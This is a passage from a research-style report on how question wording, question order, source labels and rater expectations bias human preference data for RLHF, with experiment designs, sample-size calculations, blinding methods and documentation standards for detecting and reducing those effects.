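In the largest experiment, every group answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" One group of 39 people also saw the points for each stretch, a group of 43 saw the regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Showing people either number made their choices agree with it more often (p < 0.01).

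The change, a context effect in the strict sense, carried over into the learned reward functions. When the training formula assumed the same way of judging, reward functions learned from either informed group led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group, except with the largest training sets, where the group that saw points did no better than the control group. But the numbers on the screen came from the true scoring rules, which a real project would not have.

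Another experiment changed only the wording of the question, with nine people in each group. People asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" chose more in line with points than people asked the control question, "Which path do you prefer?" (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how well choices matched regret. Reward functions learned from both reworded versions did better than the control's, but the researchers judged this by eye from performance curves, without a statistical test. The significance tests also compared individual choices, which are not independent because the same few people made them all.

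In a follow-up where the game involved chance, neither new wording significantly shifted choices in the intended direction. One of them, meant to encourage a different way of judging, significantly moved choices towards regret. The researchers also found that training people to add up points made their choices fit that rule much better, but the resulting reward functions performed poorly. Raters can therefore follow a developer's rule closely and still make choices from which the right reward is hard to recover.

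The nearest evidence for language models comes from comparing rating formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons of the same answers. Among 500 human comparisons, the two formats gave different results 59% of the time. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which neither gave a tie. Some of the difference between formats is ordinary disagreement between people, since those who all made direct comparisons agreed with the majority only 63% of the time.

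Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. Human judges compared the small model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The small model won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored the answers instead of comparing them, the two reward models brought nearly equal gains, of 5.0 and 4.3 points.

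The feedback format seems to have affected which answers the system chose, and the evaluation format affected which system looked better. However, the training feedback came from GPT-3.5, because that many human ratings would have cost too much. The reward models were also trained with different formulas and amounts of data, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a reward model trained on human choices made under two sets of instructions. Raters were told to prefer helpful and honest answers in one part of an Anthropic dataset, and answers that did not go along with harmful requests in the other. A standard reward model combines both goals into a single score for each answer. The researchers trained a version that predicts a range of possible rewards instead, and it detected the conflict between the two goals without information about which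 instructions applied. Because the two parts also contained different conversations, the result does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

No known experiment has randomly assigned raters of chatbot answers to different earlier questions, source labels or descriptions of the model, and then trained a reward model on each group's choices. The case that shifted ratings change a trained language model therefore depends on the algebra, the driving game, and classifiers such as those of Kern and colleagues, which differed only slightly when the question order changed.

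## Detecting the effects and redesigning the rating procedure

A developer could run the missing experiment with its existing raters. Half would see one version of the form and half another, and both groups would still produce preference data. Developers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts choices held back from training, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test misses any bias the held-back choices share with the training data.

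### A split-ballot experiment in a live project

To test whether scoring two answers for accuracy changes which one raters then prefer, a developer should randomly assign each rater to one version of the form and use that version for every item. Switching versions between items would require fewer raters, since each person would serve as their own comparison. But someone who has just scored accuracy on one item will probably still be thinking about accuracy on the next, whichever version they see, and this would make the effect look smaller than it is.

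The developer should randomize separately within each vendor, language and week. Otherwise the experiment could have the same problem as NVIDIA's data, in which the vendor, the language and perhaps the training all differed together. Both versions should also cover the same pairs of answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in their smaller driving-game experiments by replacing each excluded participant with a new one who judged the same pairs. The developer should still report how many raters dropped out of each version, because a longer form may drive away impatient raters and leave the two groups different.

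The share of raters who choose the more accurate answer is a better outcome measure than the share who choose the left-hand one. Because the software shuffles the sides, about half the raters will choose the left-hand answer however the form is designed. People who take no part in the experiment should judge beforehand which answer is more accurate. The most informative pairs are those in which one answer is more accurate and the other more helpful, because a change in how raters weigh these qualities can reverse the result.

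The simplest safe way to analyse the results is to calculate how often each rater chose the more accurate answer and compare the two groups' averages. This avoids the main mistake, which is treating 50 choices by one person as if 50 people had made them. Dandekar and colleagues did much the same in the driving study. The usual alternative, a regression model for repeated ratings, assumes that an influence shifts answers evenly along the whole scale, and they had only 46 people per group to fit it with. Averaging loses some information, such as which pairs produced the shift, but a large project can recover this using a logistic regression with separate terms for version, rater and pair.

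### How many raters it takes

Suppose the accuracy question raises the share choosing the more accurate answer from 50% to 53%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs a gap about 2.8 times its standard error. With n independent comparisons per version, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.5/n), so

n = 0.5 × (2.8/0.03)² ≈ 4,360

Because choices by the same rater are not independent, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's choices. With 50 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the experiment needs about 8,630 comparisons, or 173 raters, per version.

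| Comparisons per rater | Raters per version if ρ = 0.02 | Raters per version if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 515 | 633 |
| 50 | 173 | 301 |
| 200 | 109 | 239 |

Asking each rater for more comparisons soon stops helping. If the correlation within one rater's choices is 0.02, each version needs at least about 87 raters, however many comparisons each rater makes. A developer should estimate this correlation from a first batch before fixing the size of the experiment. It is separate from the correlation between the judgments of RLHF raters who share working conditions, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note nobody has directly measured.

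The two versions together need about 17,300 choices, which is a lot for an academic study but not for a large labelling project. NVIDIA's 40,476 comparisons, with at least three ratings each, required more than 120,000 ratings. A smaller project can still look for larger effects, since detecting a shift from 50% to 60% would take fewer than 20 raters per version.

### Repeated items and the rater-state audit

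Ghafouri and colleagues recommend cheaper checks, such as giving raters a few items twice in separate sessions or showing them the same request in different words. They concede that checking every judgment this way would cost too much, and they do not say how small a subset would be enough. Screening out unreliable raters in advance is unlikely to replace these checks, because in PluriHarms, raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency.

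Repeating items can miss a context effect entirely. A rater who scores accuracy first on every item may give the same rating both times, yet might have given a different one if another question had come first. To detect the effect, the project has to change the context between the two ratings.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a related problem, to test whether distressing or exhausting work changes what raters prefer. A company with internal records would look at how many distressing prompts each rater had recently seen, how long they had been working, and when the instructions changed. It would then check whether preferences drifted during sessions or shifted for many raters at once. The hypothesis would lose support if the drift disappeared after the company accounted for prompt topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

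The same records could reveal some context effects. If a project added an accuracy question in March, verdicts on similar pairs might shift that month. But a question that was on the form from the first day would produce no such shift, and a new model introduced in the same week as the question could explain a shift just as well.

Outsiders rarely have such records, so the audit also includes a test of finished models. Auditors would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each. They would then measure features such as how soon an answer acknowledges the user's feelings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under strain will favour immediate, unconditional validation, so a model trained on those raters' choices should show more of it on distressing subjects but not on neutral ones.

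This test could find the pattern but not its cause, because a company may have made its model warm on purpose. The planned pilot, which has no results yet, would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o, not people, rated the newly generated comparisons used in that model's preference training. The pilot could therefore show that the measurements work, or that an AI judge passed on its own style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that tracing the pattern to the state of human raters would require data on individual raters or a controlled experiment.

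### Hiding the source

Blinding is the easiest remedy for label effects, which moved choices by 4 to 7.5 percentage points when people saw true labels. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names toward its rankings, according to its *FAQ*. Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but those votes do not affect the rankings. After each anonymous vote the site draws new models, even within the same chat, so visitors cannot simply apply the names they just learned to the next vote.

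Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels. If the developer then releases the model, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

A model's writing style can identify it even when its name is hidden. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a test with four smaller models, asking them for plain text without formatting only lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%. The classifier had learned from 10,000 texts per model, and people may do much worse. But Arena reveals the models' names after every vote, so regular visitors could learn to recognize a favourite.

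Having another model rewrite both answers in the same style would not reliably hide their sources, since the classifier was still right more than 90% of the time after rephrasing or translation. It would also change the text that raters are supposed to judge.

Taking both answers from the same model works better. The classifier was at most 59.6% accurate at telling apart texts that one model had produced with any two sampling settings, where guessing gives 50%. Lambert reports that developers already prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are training or closely related models, because such data make RLHF more effective. Using a single model doesn't work for a leaderboard, which compares different models, and it gives raters less varied answers to choose from.

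If the answers must come from different models, a project can ask raters to guess which model wrote a few of them. This should happen at the end of the raters' last session, because asking earlier would prompt them to guess while they rate. The accuracy of their guesses would show how well the blinding worked, though a link between guesses and preferences would not by itself prove bias.

### Moving and separating the questions

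Blinding does not remove the effects of question order. A simple remedy is to ask for the overall preference first, as PRISM did with its ratings, but this fully protects only the first item in a session from those effects. By the second pair, the rater has answered the accuracy question and knows it is coming again. Raters may also adjust their later scores to fit the preference they just gave. Asking for the preference first would also require NVIDIA to give up its rule for converting differences in helpfulness scores into strengths of preference.

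Raters could instead make all their comparisons first and score individual qualities in a second pass. In the tweet experiments, however, people applied each label less often in the second pass, perhaps because they were tired. Using separate raters for each task avoids both problems, but it means paying two people to read every pair, which could nearly double the cost when answers are long. It also makes it impossible to check whether a rater's comparisons are consistent with their own scores.

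Putting questions on separate screens is a weaker remedy, because raters remember the previous screen. It can even create an order effect. In YouGov's experiment, the order in which people rated the two parties mattered only when each party had its own screen. In the tweet experiment, separate screens also raised the share of tweets that people marked as offensive. A project that separates its questions this way should therefore test the new layout as it would any other version.

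Rotating the question order takes little effort once the software supports it. Question order still affects how raters weigh different qualities, and rotation only averages those effects. But if a project records which order each rater saw, it can continuously measure the effects by comparing ratings between orders, as in a split-ballot experiment.

Five questions have 120 possible orders, but five orders are enough to put each question in each position once. Each new order moves the first question of the previous order to the end. This mostly keeps the same questions next to each other, so random orders are better if the developer suspects that one question affects the next. Either way, each rater should keep one order throughout, for the same reason that they should keep one version of the form.

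### Expectations and demonstrations

A project can also record what raters expect of the model and adjust for it, but the adjustment has to take the right form. If high expectations raise both answers equally, they cancel out of the Bradley–Terry formula, and adding an expectation score for each rater changes nothing. The score has to multiply something that differs between the answers. For example, the developer could add this term to the reward gap:

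b × e × (LA − LB)

Here e is the rater's expectation, LA and LB are the lengths of the two answers, and b is how much more weight trusting raters give to length. The developer must choose a value of e for training the model, but cannot determine from the data which level of trust is right.

The question about expectations, like the one about raters' views of the AI's mind, should come in a separate survey some weeks earlier, although the project will lose the raters who do not take part in both the survey and the rating.

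Written comments are an alternative to a rating scale. In the driving study, Dandekar and colleagues asked people after the videos which skills the car should learn. They then had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 10, how safe each reply made the car seem. Replies from people who had seen the unsafe video scored lower.

Dandekar and colleagues would rather correct raters' expectations. In projects that alternate between rating and training, they recommend showing raters recent examples of the model's behaviour before each round. The developer only has to run the current model to produce these examples. The driving study did not test whether accurate demonstrations lead to a better trained model.

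A few examples can mislead even if the developer picks them at random. If a model makes a serious error in 10% of its answers, three random examples will include no serious errors 73% of the time. With thirty examples, that chance falls to 4%, but few raters would read thirty. A project could instead show ten examples, one of them with a serious error, and tell raters that this matches the measured rate.

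### Correcting the data afterwards

A project that has randomized its rating forms can estimate how each version changes the weight raters give to accuracy, and then train the reward model as if everyone had used one version. This needs no extra raters. But it corrects only for differences that the project varied and recorded, and someone still has to choose which version to use.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a correction that needs no such experiment. They use a form of the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality parameter, β:

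P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

If β is 0, raters choose at random and their choices reveal nothing about the rewards. As β rises, raters choose the higher-reward answer more consistently. Developers usually give β one fixed value for all choices. Horter and colleagues have a language model read the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced that choice. They then set

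β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05, so the second choice has almost no effect on training.

The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke known biases. In one well-known question, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger dataset, the original model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After training on the simulated choices, it did so 1.8% of the time with β fixed at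 1 and 67.6% of the time with the adjusted β.

The improvement depended on how well the AI judge recognized each type of bias. It exceeded 80 points for every type that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but was at most 1 point for the four types on which the judge scored below 55%. The method therefore works largely by using the judge's assessments to override the raters' choices. Suppose 60% of raters choose A, but the judge assigns a β of 0.2 to their choices and 0.9 to choices of B. The reward model will then learn a gap of about 1.6 in favour of B. This corrects the ratings if the majority fell for a fallacy, but misrepresents their preference if they simply liked A better.

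Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. Ghafouri and colleagues object more broadly to relying on better noise models, because a single scale of reliability does not distinguish a rater with no opinion from a rater whose opinion depends on the context. The two need different treatment.

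The method is also poorly suited to detecting context effects, because the judge does not see the earlier question or the source label. Raters might choose the more accurate answer after a question about accuracy and the more helpful answer without that question. Either choice looks reasonable on its own, so only a comparison between groups of raters would reveal the effect.

### Influencing raters on purpose

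Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately influenced raters, rather than trying to remove influences, so that people's choices would fit the formula that model training assumes. They showed participants scores, reworded the question, and trained people to follow a rule. For the training, ten people learned to add up the points in each stretch of driving, ten learned to judge it by regret, and a control group of ten learned only how the game worked. The two groups taught a rule saw a worked example and practised with feedback before judging 50 pairs each.

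Both trained groups followed their rule more closely than the control group did (p < 0.01), but only the regret group's choices produced better reward functions than the control group's. The paper's conclusion that all the training methods produced better reward functions contradicts its own results for the points group.

A real project cannot train raters on the true scoring rules of its task, because nobody has written them down. The researchers therefore taught the rules in the driving game and tested new groups of ten people in a spaceship game with different scoring. People who had learned to add up points carried the rule over. Those who had learned regret followed it no more closely than the control group did. They also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them. The control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which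 left less room for improvement.

Even so, reward functions learned from both trained groups did better in the new game than those learned from the control group. It is hard to explain why the regret training helped if it did not change how well people followed the rule. Each group had only ten people, so the result needs replicating.

Rewording a question takes almost no effort, while training takes up raters' time and can tire them out. It is unclear how much either method would help with chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models deals with single answers, where their rules largely stop differing. They expect the methods to be more useful for models that carry out long tasks.

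They also suggest collecting several sets of preferences under different rules. People who judge outcomes will prefer winning a lottery to losing it, while people who judge decisions will prefer not to buy a ticket. A model could learn from both. Similarly, a chatbot developer could ask some raters which answer is more accurate and others which they would rather receive. The developer would then have to decide openly how much each set of ratings should count, instead of letting question order determine this.

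### When steering is calibration and when it is manipulation

Dandekar and colleagues count a demonstration as calibration if it shows raters a representative sample of what the model does, and as manipulation if its examples are chosen to push raters towards a preferred outcome. By this test, showing only a car's worst moments is manipulation, even if all the footage is real.

The test is harder to apply to a question's wording, because no wording is a representative sample of anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not what those people value. They could check this in the driving game because they had taught participants the scoring rules. A chatbot developer usually doesn't know what raters value before asking them, so it can't easily tell whether a question reveals their values or changes them.

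Teaching raters to put accuracy first is ordinary training if their job is to apply the developer's standards, but not if the developer wants to learn the raters' own values. Suppose raters compare two replies about assisted dying. Asking which reply shows more compassion may favour one, and asking which shows more respect for life may favour the other. Both questions are honest, but a developer who picks one has partly decided the issue for the raters.

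A developer can defend a change in wording as calibration if they write down which error the new question should correct and then test whether it does, but not if they try six wordings and keep the one that produces the most convenient preferences. A further safeguard is to use only methods that the developer would be willing to explain to the raters afterwards.

Telling raters what their work is for can also influence them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people changed their judgments because they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own views to teach it a norm. Dandekar and colleagues told participants that their choices would help improve a self-driving car, to make them think about how a learning car might behave.

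### A protocol for one comparison task

Suppose a developer collecting preferences for a consumer-advice chatbot wants to know whether having raters score accuracy first changes which answers they prefer. The experiment could run as follows.

1. The developer takes pairs of answers from its current model. Two specialists who will not be raters mark which answer in each pair is more accurate and which is more helpful. The developer keeps 250 pairs in which each answer is better on one quality, and 50 check pairs in which one answer is better on both.
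2. The software assigns 350 raters at random to two equal groups, separately within each vendor and language. Each rater judges 50 of the main pairs and 10 of the check pairs, in random order and with the sides shuffled. Every pair then gets 35 ratings from each group.
3. Both groups read the same instructions and complete the same practice items, none of which mention accuracy scores. One group only compares the answers. The other scores both answers for accuracy before each comparison.
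4. The developer works out how often each rater chose the more accurate answer in the main pairs, and compares the two groups' averages. It decides on this analysis, and on the rules for excluding raters, before collecting any data.
5. The developer looks at the check pairs separately. If the accuracy question changes the winner in many of them, it may be making raters read more carefully, not just changing how they weigh the two qualities.

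With a within-rater correlation of 0.02, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.1 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a 3-point shift most of the time, but showing that an effect is negligible takes more data. If the question had no effect, the results would rule out a shift of more than 4 points about 93% of the time, but one of more than 3 points only about 61%. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how large a shift would matter.

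If the forms produce different choices, the developer can use each form for half of the next full batch and train one reward model on each half. It would count how often the two models pick different winners among new pairs of answers. As a baseline, it also needs to train two reward models on random halves of the data from a single form, because they too will sometimes disagree.

The first weeks of a data contract are a good time for the experiment. Lambert says projects expect to throw away a larger share of the early data anyway. The developer can then use the better form for the rest of the contract.

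### What a dataset's documentation should disclose

A published opinion poll normally includes the wording of its questions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF should meet similar standards because it is partly a form of survey research. They examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, and conclude that current disclosure does not let outsiders properly judge whose values a model reflects. They also find that RLHF projects fall short of survey standards for defining whom the raters represent and showing that the ratings measure what they should.

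For anyone to assess context effects, the documentation of a preference dataset should include:

- every screen in the order raters saw it, including questions whose answers the project did not release
- what raters learned about the purpose of the work, the source of the answers and the model's abilities or nature
- whether the two answers in each pair came from the same model, and whether any source labels were false
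- how the project recruited, trained and tested its raters, with the practice items and their expected answers
- an anonymous rater code for each rating, with the version of the form, the position in the session, the time and the side on which each answer appeared
- the ratings that the project discarded, and its rules for discarding them
- the dates of any changes to the form, the instructions or the models
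- the results of any split-ballot experiments or repeated items, including those that found no effect

Publishing exact times could help someone identify a rater, but the order of the ratings and the approximate date would be enough for most analyses. According to Lambert, data vendors' standard contracts often prohibit buyers from openly releasing what they make with the data, so a developer has to negotiate permission to release it before the work begins. A developer that cannot release any ratings may still be able to publish the form and instructions, especially if it wrote them.
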